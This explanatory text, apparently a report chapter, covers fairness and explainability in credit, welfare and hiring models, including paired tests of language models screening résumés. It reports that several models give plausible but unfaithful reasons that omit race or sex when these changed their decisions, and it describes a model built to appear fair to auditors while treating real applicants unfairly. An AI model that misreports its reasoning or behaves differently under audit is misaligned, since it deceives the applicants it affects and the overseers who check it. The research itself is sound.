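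An analyst who only checked how much weight the formula gives to sex would have found nothing, because sex isn't in it. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* that some researchers treat a low weight on a protected attribute as a guarantee of equal selection rates. Rates can still differ when the weight is low, because proxies can carry the same information. A model may also need to use the attribute to make the rates equal, by correcting for a difference between groups.

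COMPAS illustrates the second problem. Among defendants with scores of 8 or more, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who assumed that a score meant the same risk for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Real loan data also show that a model can produce unequal outcomes even when it leaves out protected attributes. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) examines 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Under a simple, readable model without any sensitive attributes, the approval rate for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group was 0.67 times that for everyone else (the disparate-impact ratio). At that ratio, if the lender approved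 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40% of this group. Among creditworthy applicants, the group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower than everyone else's, so different default rates alone are unlikely to explain the disparity.

A neural network was more accurate than the simple model, with an AUC of 0.792 compared with 0.734, but less equal, with a ratio of only 0.58. It was probably better at combining permitted features into a proxy, although these figures can't confirm that. Giving different weights to the training cases raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 0.011. A method that penalises a model if a second model can predict people's group from its output reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. The corrections worked on past applications, but a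 lender would still have to check them on new ones.

### Changing a person's group and everything that follows from it

Some definitions of fairness do apply to one person's decision. The best known is counterfactual fairness, which, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, put it, requires a prediction to stay the same when the person's protected attribute changes "in a causally consistent way". In symbols,

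P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(b) = y | x, a) for every output y.

The person has features x and belongs to group a. Ŷ(a) is the model's output for her as she is, and Ŷ(b) is what the output would have been if she had belonged to group b and everything that depends on group membership had changed too.

This test is stricter than changing one entry on a form, or only the name on a job application. Suppose a woman with an income of 36, a debt of 12 and two years in her job applies to the invented bank. Her score is −0.06, and the bank refuses her. Changing the sex on her form would not change her score, because the formula does not use sex. But suppose that, in a causal model, women's career breaks shorten their time in a job by two years. As a man, she would have had four years in her job and a score of 0.54, and the bank would have approved her, so the refusal fails the test.

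It would pass under a causal model in which sex has no effect on time in a job. The bank could also accept the first model but argue that job history is a legitimate reason to refuse someone, whatever caused the difference. Path-specific versions of the definition allow this by blocking some causal paths from sex to the decision and permitting others, so somebody has to decide which paths are acceptable. An explanation can show the paths in the chosen model, but not whether the model is right or a path is fair.

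Deck and colleagues report a more basic objection, that sex and race may not be attributes that can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same. Career breaks and lower pay may be part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, rather than separate effects of her sex.

Even so, the idea has attracted public bodies. Statistics Netherlands' *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* describes a method by a researcher, Helwegen, that requires the output to stay the same if a person's background were changed from non-Western to Western. The method estimates the causal links from data and expert knowledge. The city of Amsterdam responded when Helwegen looked for an organisation to try it.

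### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam also ran one of the most careful tests of whether a readable model can be fair. Dutch authorities had already caused several scandals with software meant to detect benefit fraud. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them.

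The city gave the model, its code and summary results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which published its findings with two partners in June 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds interviews with the people involved.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes a joint one for a pair of features, and adds up their contributions. A person can therefore look up exactly how a feature such as the number of addresses on file affects the score. The model used 15 features, including assets and earlier benefits, and flagged everyone with a score above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postal codes.

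The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "worth investigating", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The label was also partly a matter of opinion, so the model could learn the caseworkers' prejudices.

Lighthouse Reports calculated four fairness measures for the first version. Here, "wrongly flagged" means that the application did not warrant an investigation.

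| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applications not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The COMPAS dispute had the same pattern and the same cause. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in these data were labelled "worth investigating".

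The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted the groups to share the burden of needless investigations equally. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, who had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

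To correct the model, the city changed the weights of the training cases. A standard formula for such weights is

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both.

For example, suppose 1,000 cases divide equally between two nationality groups, and 300 people in one group and 200 in the other are labelled "worth investigating". If the label were unrelated to nationality, we would expect 250 in each group. The 300 cases therefore each get a weight of 250/300, or 0.83, and the 200 each get 250/200, or 1.25. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to learn proxies for it.

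In Amsterdam, reweighting almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. As expected from the arithmetic, the gap in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged grew. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women.

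The Participation Council, a committee that represents welfare recipients, opposed the system most strongly. Its feedback persuaded the city to use fewer features and leave out age. But the committee wanted the city to stop the whole experiment, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. The model's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But in the pilot the bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging more Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. Women were also 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Smart Check led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications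 that warranted investigation.

The threshold was probably too low, because the label "worth investigating" was far more common in the training data than in real life. Raising it could have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain, but chance may have contributed. For instance, if half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a relative difference of 22% between the sexes would be about 3 percentage points. A gap of that size would occur about one time in ten even if the model treated women and men alike.

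Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, but admitted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. In November 2023, the city official responsible stopped the project, and later said he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm. The city estimated the project's cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. It went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it.

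Because the formula was readable, outsiders could inspect every feature, and the council could argue about which ones to use. But the formula presumably stayed the same between the last successful test and the pilot, so nobody could have seen the reversal by reading it. The mix of applicants had changed, or the way employees judged the applications had. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university news outlet Cursor, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that one can really establish discrimination only after it has happened. That is a good reason to monitor a system after its launch and to keep the first trial small.

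### Whether explanations help people to be fair

Many researchers hope that explanations will help people who work with a model notice and correct its biases. Deck and colleagues found seven typical claims about explanations and fairness in 175 articles. The claims were often vague about what kind of fairness they meant and how explanations would produce it. One claim is that explanations make people *feel* that a model is fair, which is harmful if the model is biased.

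Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested the hope more directly in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). Participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. They saw ten applicants at a time, and the model predicted timely repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. Some participants saw each applicant's sex, while others instead saw the applicant's university, which was a proxy for sex because some were women's colleges. Some also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

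The charts helped people notice the bias when sex was on the form, but not when the model used the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts agreed with the biased predictions more often, so their decisions were less fair. Even people who recognised the bias did not reliably correct for it.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model favoured men, and told some of them which universities were mostly female. When the bias came through the applicant's university, participants recognised the unfairness more often if they were told both facts, or if they were told only the first but also saw the charts. They then predicted that more women would repay. Some of the useful information was therefore about groups, which a chart of one applicant's features could not show.

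Goyal and colleagues review earlier experiments, which also had mixed results. In one, comparisons with similar cases helped people see that a model treated some cases unfairly, while general descriptions of the model made it seem fairer. In another, people who saw that a model used a protected attribute overruled it more often, including when overruling it made the decisions less fair. In a third, explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after the researchers took the model away.

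Showing the group comparison itself may work better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole. The cases came from the COMPAS data, but the researchers copied each criminal history so that it appeared equally often for Black and white men and women. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI system's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a display of the system's ethnic bias.

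People's decisions showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity with the display than when they decided alone. But the recommendations were balanced between groups, so they could have reduced bias without the display. Decisions were only marginally fairer with the display than with the same kind of recommendations without it. The bias figures were also random numbers, so participants may have responded to a reminder about bias rather than to information about a model. A trial with a biased model would be more informative.

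### What an audit of explanations can prove

Two applicants can get the same decision for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two people who are identical except for their protected group. The model approves both, but gives more weight to debts for one and to income for the other. Approval rates would not reveal this difference, but comparing the explanations might. Popoola and Sheppard call applying the same criteria to people regardless of their group "procedural fairness".

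Popoola and Sheppard also argue that an audit using only a model's inputs and outputs gives "a lower bound on procedural fairness, never a certificate". Explanations can be made to hide unfairness, for instance by building a model that treats an auditor's artificial test cases fairly and real applicants unfairly. The auditor could then see the same explanations as for a fair model.

The second half of that sentence is right, but the first seems backwards. If an audit finds some unfair treatment, there may be more, so the audit gives a lower bound on *un*fairness. A clean result doesn't set a minimum on how fair the model is.

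The argument is also weaker if the auditor can read the model, as Amsterdam's auditors could, or can study the decisions that real applicants received. ProPublica used court records to compare error rates, so its comparison did not depend on Northpointe being honest about its formula.

### When one group has to change more

Counterfactual explanations can show whether refused applicants in one group must change more to qualify than those in another, which approval rates don't show. Suppose the invented bank refuses 30% of women and 30% of men, but the refused women score −0.9 on average and the refused men −0.3. Each extra year in a job adds 0.3 to the score. If years employed is the only thing they can change, the average refused woman has to wait three years to qualify and the average refused man only one. Ustun and colleagues found a similar gap for young borrowers when the training data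 left them out.

Popoola and Sheppard state the requirement as

average cost of recourse in group a ≈ average cost of recourse in group b.

Averages can hide people who have no recourse at all, so an auditor should report their share separately. If raises are harder for women to get than for men, women face a greater burden when both need the same amount of extra income.

Similar applicants can receive different advice. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes two refused applicants with comparable finances. A program advises one to earn 10,000 more, and the other to find a co-signer and improve his credit score. The paper also cites research in which small changes to the data meant that marginalised groups needed up to 20 times as much effort to reverse a decision.

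Their own method gives similar people similar advice, works about equally well for each group, and offers each group a comparable number of options. This can correct a program that gives one group careless advice. But the method doesn't change the lender's model, so it can recommend only changes that would already reverse the decision. In the invented bank, the average refused woman would still be 0.9 points short. The method could make the advice more equal by recommending a longer wait to the men, but that would not help her. To reduce her wait, the bank would have to change the formula or the cut-off.

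## Language models that screen job applicants

ProPublica could compare COMPAS's error rates because court records showed who had reoffended. Employers rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Researchers who study hiring therefore often use a paired test, which doesn't require that knowledge. They submit applications that are alike except for a signal of race or sex, usually a name, and compare how often each kind leads to an interview.

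In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known test for racial discrimination in hiring, in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. As Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

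An employer might notice two identical résumés, but a language model handles each request separately, so researchers can give it exactly the same résumé twice. Only the pairs with different decisions matter. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white candidate gets an interview, c is the number in which only the Black candidate does, and n is the number of all pairs, then

gap = (b − c) / n.

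McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the gap:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If neither name had an advantage, a χ² above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, and χ² was about 186. Because 443 pairs still favoured the other name, a changed decision in a single pair doesn't show which group a model favours overall.

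A paired test can't show whether a model chooses good employees. It also misses proxies that both résumés share, such as a career break.

### Details that brought the bias back

Earlier studies had found that an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove gaps of this kind. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined whether such instructions still worked in more realistic conditions. They used up to 120 real résumés from information technology, with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman. Each prompt told the model to screen candidates and included one of four instructions:

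- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning that race, sex and similar characteristics must not influence the decision, even in favour of disadvantaged groups
- advice to look for hidden assumptions and for unnecessary requirements that might exclude protected groups
- a long statement that favouring any group only replaces one bias with another

With a short prompt, the gaps were small. The researchers then added to the prompt a company's name, the location of the job and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows how much more often each model selected Black candidates for interviews than white ones, in percentage points, when the company was Meta and the model answered only "yes" or "no". Each figure is the average over the four instructions, and a negative number means the model favoured white candidates. The last column gives the gap after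 the researchers edited the model's internal representation of race and sex.

| Model | Short prompt | With company details | With company details, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | not tested |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
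| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

The models also tended to favour women over men, usually by less. Mistral's average gap between the sexes was 6.8 points.

The anti-bias instructions do not seem to be the cause of the gaps. Mistral's largest racial gap, 14.9 points, came with the advice about hidden assumptions, which warns against excluding protected groups, but its gap was still 13.0 points with the statement that explicitly opposes favouring anyone. Meta's description of its culture also praised diversity, so Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages for the three commercial models, and the gaps stayed about the same. Details about General Motors and about a Palantir job in Texas produced gaps in the same direction.

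Other changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the racial gap almost disappeared for Gemini and was 2.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's gap was nearly 4 points and in the same direction under all four instructions, so Karvonen and Marks understate it when they describe these results as no measurable bias. The gaps grew to between 4.6 and 7.8 points when the prompt asked the models to accept only about the top 10% of candidates.

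A small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference when few candidates are selected. With the advice about hidden assumptions and the demand for top candidates, GPT-4o selected 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of white candidates for interviews, a gap of 6.3 points but twice the rate.

These prompts were still less realistic than a real job posting because they included little about the job's duties, which are normally the main thing to compare with a résumé. A model with few requirements to check may give more weight to other details.

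### A college in place of a name

Employers sometimes remove names from applications to prevent discrimination. To see whether that would help, Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added one line about membership in a college's alumni technology network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The researchers chose colleges of roughly similar academic standing and matched them by city, with Howard and Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse and Emory in Atlanta.

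With the details about Meta included, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each selected candidates from the Black colleges for interviews 7.6 points more often. The gap was about 2.5 points for the other two open models. The résumés didn't state anyone's race, so the college probably acted as a proxy for it. But colleges also differ in prestige and in the subjects they are known for, and this comparison alone can't rule out that the models responded to those differences.

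### Reasons that fit both decisions

An employer may not be able to catch this kind of bias by reading the model's reasons. Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Karvonen and Marks examined these texts in the tests where the commercial models had shown statistically significant bias. They searched for words related to race and sex, and asked GPT-4o to look for any sign that race or sex had influenced the decision. They found no justification that mentioned race or gender with either method.

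They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, whose training had included practice in reasoning at length. In one setting, it selected Black candidates and women for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than white candidates and men. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's identity, but identity never appeared in its reasoning as a factor.

One of these résumés described a long IT career in the military. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, Claude recommended an interview and wrote that skills from government work were transferable. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, it rejected him, partly because most of his experience was in government and the military. In both cases it also wrote that the résumé's format could be more polished.

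These reasons fail Lipton's difference condition, because both candidates had the same military background and formatting. A recruiter who saw only Baker's rejection couldn't have noticed this. The pair can't show whether race or sex made the difference, because the two names differ in both. Some of the 63 changes may also have been due to chance.

Claude's reasons were plausible, meaning that a reader would find them relevant and convincing, but they were not faithful, because they left out something that influenced the decisions. A reader can judge plausibility from the text alone, but checking faithfulness requires an experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* gives an example unrelated to race or sex. When models were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, they sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a coherent argument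 each time.

### Searching for influences that the reasoning leaves out

Karvonen and Marks had decided in advance to look for race and sex. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search, so that nobody has to name the suspected influence. A language model reads 30 of the inputs and proposes features that might matter. For each feature, another model writes two versions of every input, one with more of the feature and one with less. The system reports a hidden influence if two conditions hold:

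1. McNemar's test shows that the feature changes decisions more often in one direction than in the other.
2. Among the pairs with different decisions, the reasoning cites the feature as a factor in no more than 30%.

The researchers ran the system on seven models, using 1,336 pairings of résumés and job descriptions from Karvonen and Marks's work. It found that sex had a hidden influence in five models, always in favour of women, and that race had one in five, always in favour of Black candidates. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 points. It also found that one model, QwQ-32B, preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it.

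A loan application in the same study shows that a model's stated reasons can change to fit its decision. The applicant, a janitor, reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income suspiciously high for a janitor and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Across 1,490 such pairs of applications, the model's approval rate was 6 percentage points higher for minority applicants, and its reasoning rarely mentioned ethnicity.

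For one feature related to race, 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned race, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But a response can mention race without reporting that it influenced the decision. In loan decisions, Grok's responses sometimes noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. The system counts such a denial as a mention, so it would not report a hidden influence even if the denial were false.

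The system also relies on a language model to change only the feature in question. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed features, mostly because it is hard to write pairs that differ in only one feature. Some flawed pairs probably remained. Simple changes of name and pronoun are easier to trust than rewritten descriptions of a person's background.

Bias in a model's reasoning can also differ from bias in its answer. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases. Reading the reasoning may therefore help an employer notice bias, but reasoning that shows no bias is weak evidence of a fair decision.

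### Whether reasoning reduces bias

Having a model write out its reasons might make its decisions fairer, even if the reasons are incomplete. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest this may explain why their effects were smaller than the 6 to 12 points in Karvonen and Marks's tests. The comparison is weak because Arcuschin and colleagues used different models and prompts and deliberately excluded influences that the reasoning often cited.

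*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested whether asking models for reasons reduces the differences in how they treat men and women. It used models from 2023 and 2024 and 120 résumés from 24 fields. Neither asking for reasons nor asking the models to be fair reliably reduced the differences. But asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, so it changed the decisions that the reasons were supposed to explain.

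Their experiment also shows that one paired test can miss a bias that another detects. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they tended to rate her as better qualified. But when the researchers asked what salary to offer, most models suggested less for women. The average gap was under 3 cents per dollar.

Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on stereotyping too. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave five open models questions with a stereotypical answer, an opposite answer and the option "cannot be determined", which was always correct. Reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 76% for a Llama model on one set of questions, but lowered it from 78% to 69% for a Qwen model on another.

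Pearman and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict a model's answer from its internal numbers. The classifiers usually succeeded whether or not the model had reasoned first, and the researchers conclude that gender bias remains in the model. But successful predictions don't show that the model represents gender in a biased way, because its internal numbers should contain the answer it is about to give, biased or not.

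### Editing race and sex inside the model

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the influence of race and sex directly. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. As in TCAV, a direction in these lists can stand for a concept, so moving an activation along it adds or removes some of that concept. The method works as follows at each layer:

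1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual spread, so that numbers which always vary widely don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
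4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

The researchers did this for race and for sex, and subtracted both corrections from every activation.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, each with a spread of 1, and the group averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2). The direction between the groups is (1, 0), and the midpoint along it is 3. The edit sets the first number to 3 and leaves the second alone, so (6, 7) and (0, 7) both become (3, 7). This removes the difference along that direction. Setting the first number to zero would also remove it, but zero may be far from any value that normally occurs in the model. In early trials, that simpler method left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

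The texts in the first step were short, artificial descriptions of decisions, not résumés. Even so, the edit almost eliminated the average racial gaps in the realistic tests. Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining gaps were mostly under 1 point and never above 2.5. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out in these averages. Under individual instructions, Mistral still favoured white candidates by up to 3.2 points, and Gemma-3 12B favoured women by up to 5.4.

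Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. In the test with Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but in these two models the edit must have affected something else as well. After the edit, Gemma accepted both groups more often than it had previously accepted Black candidates, while Mistral accepted both slightly less often than it had previously accepted white ones.

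### What the edit shows about the cause

Like erasing the copyright tag from the horse pictures, the edit tests the suspected cause directly, so it is better evidence than the written reasoning. The racial gap depended on something the two directions encode. The college test supports the view that this was race rather than prestige. The directions came from texts that did not mention those colleges, yet the edit removed the Black colleges' advantage and turned it into a disadvantage of 2.1 points for Gemma-3 12B and 1.0 for Mistral.

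But a direction contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, so it might include the model's associations with disadvantage or diversity as well as race itself. Comparing the edit with equally large edits in random directions would help, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they compared their X-ray markers with random patches. The edit also cannot show why training gave the direction this influence, or that race decided any particular applicant's case.

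Conversely, a model's decisions can look fair even when the internal difference exists. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found that race, gender and social class affected how several open models internally represented a user's expertise, even where tests of behaviour showed no gap. Changing that representation changed the models' decisions in a hiring task. A model that passes a paired test may therefore still treat groups differently in another situation, although the experiment does not show how often this happens when nobody alters the representation.

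### Which groups the models favour

Not every test has found an advantage for women and Black candidates. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) gave five older models applicants' first names, but no résumés, and had them write more than two million emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. Hispanic men often had the lowest acceptance rates, and the gap between the most and least successful groups was 1.6 to 3.8 points, depending on the model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of a different kind of system, which matches résumés to jobs by comparing numerical representations of the texts. That system favoured white names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most.

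Gao and colleagues argue that the direction of the bias changed between generations of models. They gave 14 models short invented applicant profiles for real entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5 favoured white and male names. None of the models released since 2024 did so significantly, and most favoured Black and female names, by up to 3.0 points for race and 5.8 for sex. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

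The evidence for a reversal comes from a single 2023 model, GPT-3.5, whose bias depended on the task. In the emails that An and colleagues collected, it accepted women more often than men in all three ethnic groups, and accepted white men less often than average.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) provides better evidence about the cause. A language model first learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then train it on chosen examples of good answers, a stage called post-training. Wang and colleagues compared ten models with their versions from before post-training. Each model chose between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations, and the résumés stated the candidates' sex, race and disability.

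Across 20 post-trained models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of selection were about 13% higher for women than for equally qualified men. A model choosing between two such candidates would pick the woman about 53% of the time. The odds were 8% higher for Black candidates than for white ones, and 6% lower for disabled candidates than for others. In earlier experiments, human employers responded positively to Black applicants 32% less often and to disabled applicants 41% less often, but to women 4% more often.

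Post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the disadvantage of disabled candidates two and a half times as large. But it also made the weight on each qualification, which had been close to zero, 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, therefore, the advantages grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the disadvantage of disabled candidates shrank.

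To explain why disability differs, Wang and colleagues looked at the safety examples used to train Olmo-3, a model with public training data. Examples arguing for the equality of disabled people were 34% less common than those arguing for gender equality and 40% less common than those arguing for racial equality. That could explain the difference, but nobody has yet tested this by retraining the model with more such examples.

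Post-training may also explain why the results of the résumé tests mostly differ from those of the stereotype tests. Developers can train a model to be careful when it evaluates a woman's résumé without removing its tendency to assume that a nurse is female. A model can therefore be biased in favour of women in one task and against them in the other.

Tests of a model don't establish how a finished hiring product behaves. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Tests of other systems can't prove those claims or an employer's defence. The newest model Gao and colleagues tested dates from April 2026. Their prompts gave the company's name and the job's location, but not the description of the company's culture that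 Karvonen and Marks had included. GPT-5.4-mini's clean result could therefore change if an employer adds such a description.

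## Why one set of importance scores cannot answer every question

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is one of the most widely used methods for explaining a credit score or a medical prediction. Like LIME, it gives each feature a number for its share of one prediction. People use these numbers to find spurious patterns, to decide what to change before reapplying for credit, and to look for bias. But the numbers only divide the difference between a score and a baseline among the features, and models that behave in opposite ways can have the same numbers.

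### How SHAP works

In game theory, there is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features. SHAP starts from the average score in the baseline data, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected score changes at each step. A feature's effect can depend on which others are already known, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

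φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here φ_i is the attribution of feature i, M is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a bank lends an applicant the amount she asks for or the amount her income can support, whichever is smaller. She asks for €3,000, her income supports €1,000, and the baseline for both is 0. If SHAP includes her income first, the loan stays at 0 until her request is included too, so the request gets credit for the whole €1,000. In the other order, her income gets all the credit, and SHAP averages the two orders to give each €500.

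SHAP also has to fill in values for the features it has not yet revealed. Lundberg and Lee's definition takes them from people who match on the features already revealed, but most programs take them from random people in the data, which is easier. The choice matters when looking for bias. Suppose a model receives people's sex and job history, but its score is just the job history value, which is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. Half the people are men, so the average score is 0, and SHAP divides a man's score of 1 between the two features. With random people, job history gets 1 and sex gets 0, which correctly describes the formula. With matching people, each gets 0.5, because sex alone is enough to predict the score. This misdescribes the formula but shows that job history is a proxy for sex.

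Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of filling in missing features, SHAP is the only attribution of this additive form with three attractive properties. The attributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets 0, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. None of these properties concerns what would happen if the applicant changed something, so the proof does not make SHAP the correct explanation for that question.

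### How Integrated Gradients works

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method for models whose scores change smoothly enough to have a gradient. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the derivative measures how sensitive the score f is to feature i at each point. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The Expected Gradients heatmaps of the COVID-19 X-rays show the same quantity averaged over many baselines.

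In the loan example, the amount the applicant's income supports is smaller than the amount she requests all along the line, so the loan grows only with the amount her income supports. Integrated Gradients therefore gives her income the whole €1,000 and her request nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same numbers in an abstract example, call the choice between this answer and SHAP's "somewhat subjective". The choice depends on what the applicant wants to know. Asking for €4,000 wouldn't get her a larger loan, so 0 is a sensible share for the request. But the 0 doesn't show that asking for €500 would halve her loan.

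### Two shared properties

Both methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline:

φ_1 + … + φ_M = f(x) − (score of the baseline).

If the baseline is a set of people, the baseline score is their average score. Both methods are also linear. For a model without interactions, which adds up a separate function of each feature, linearity means that each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Together, the two properties determine every attribution in such a model: feature i gets f_i(x_i) minus the baseline value of f_i.

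The invented bank's model in the loan example is of this kind, so the refused man's shares of −0.4 for income, −0.3 for debt and −1.2 for years employed are his attributions under both SHAP (with random people) and Integrated Gradients.

The signs of the attributions are easy to misread. Income and debt both have negative attributions, but he should raise his income and lower his debt. His income counts against him because it is below average, and his debt because it is above average.

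### Four models and two scores

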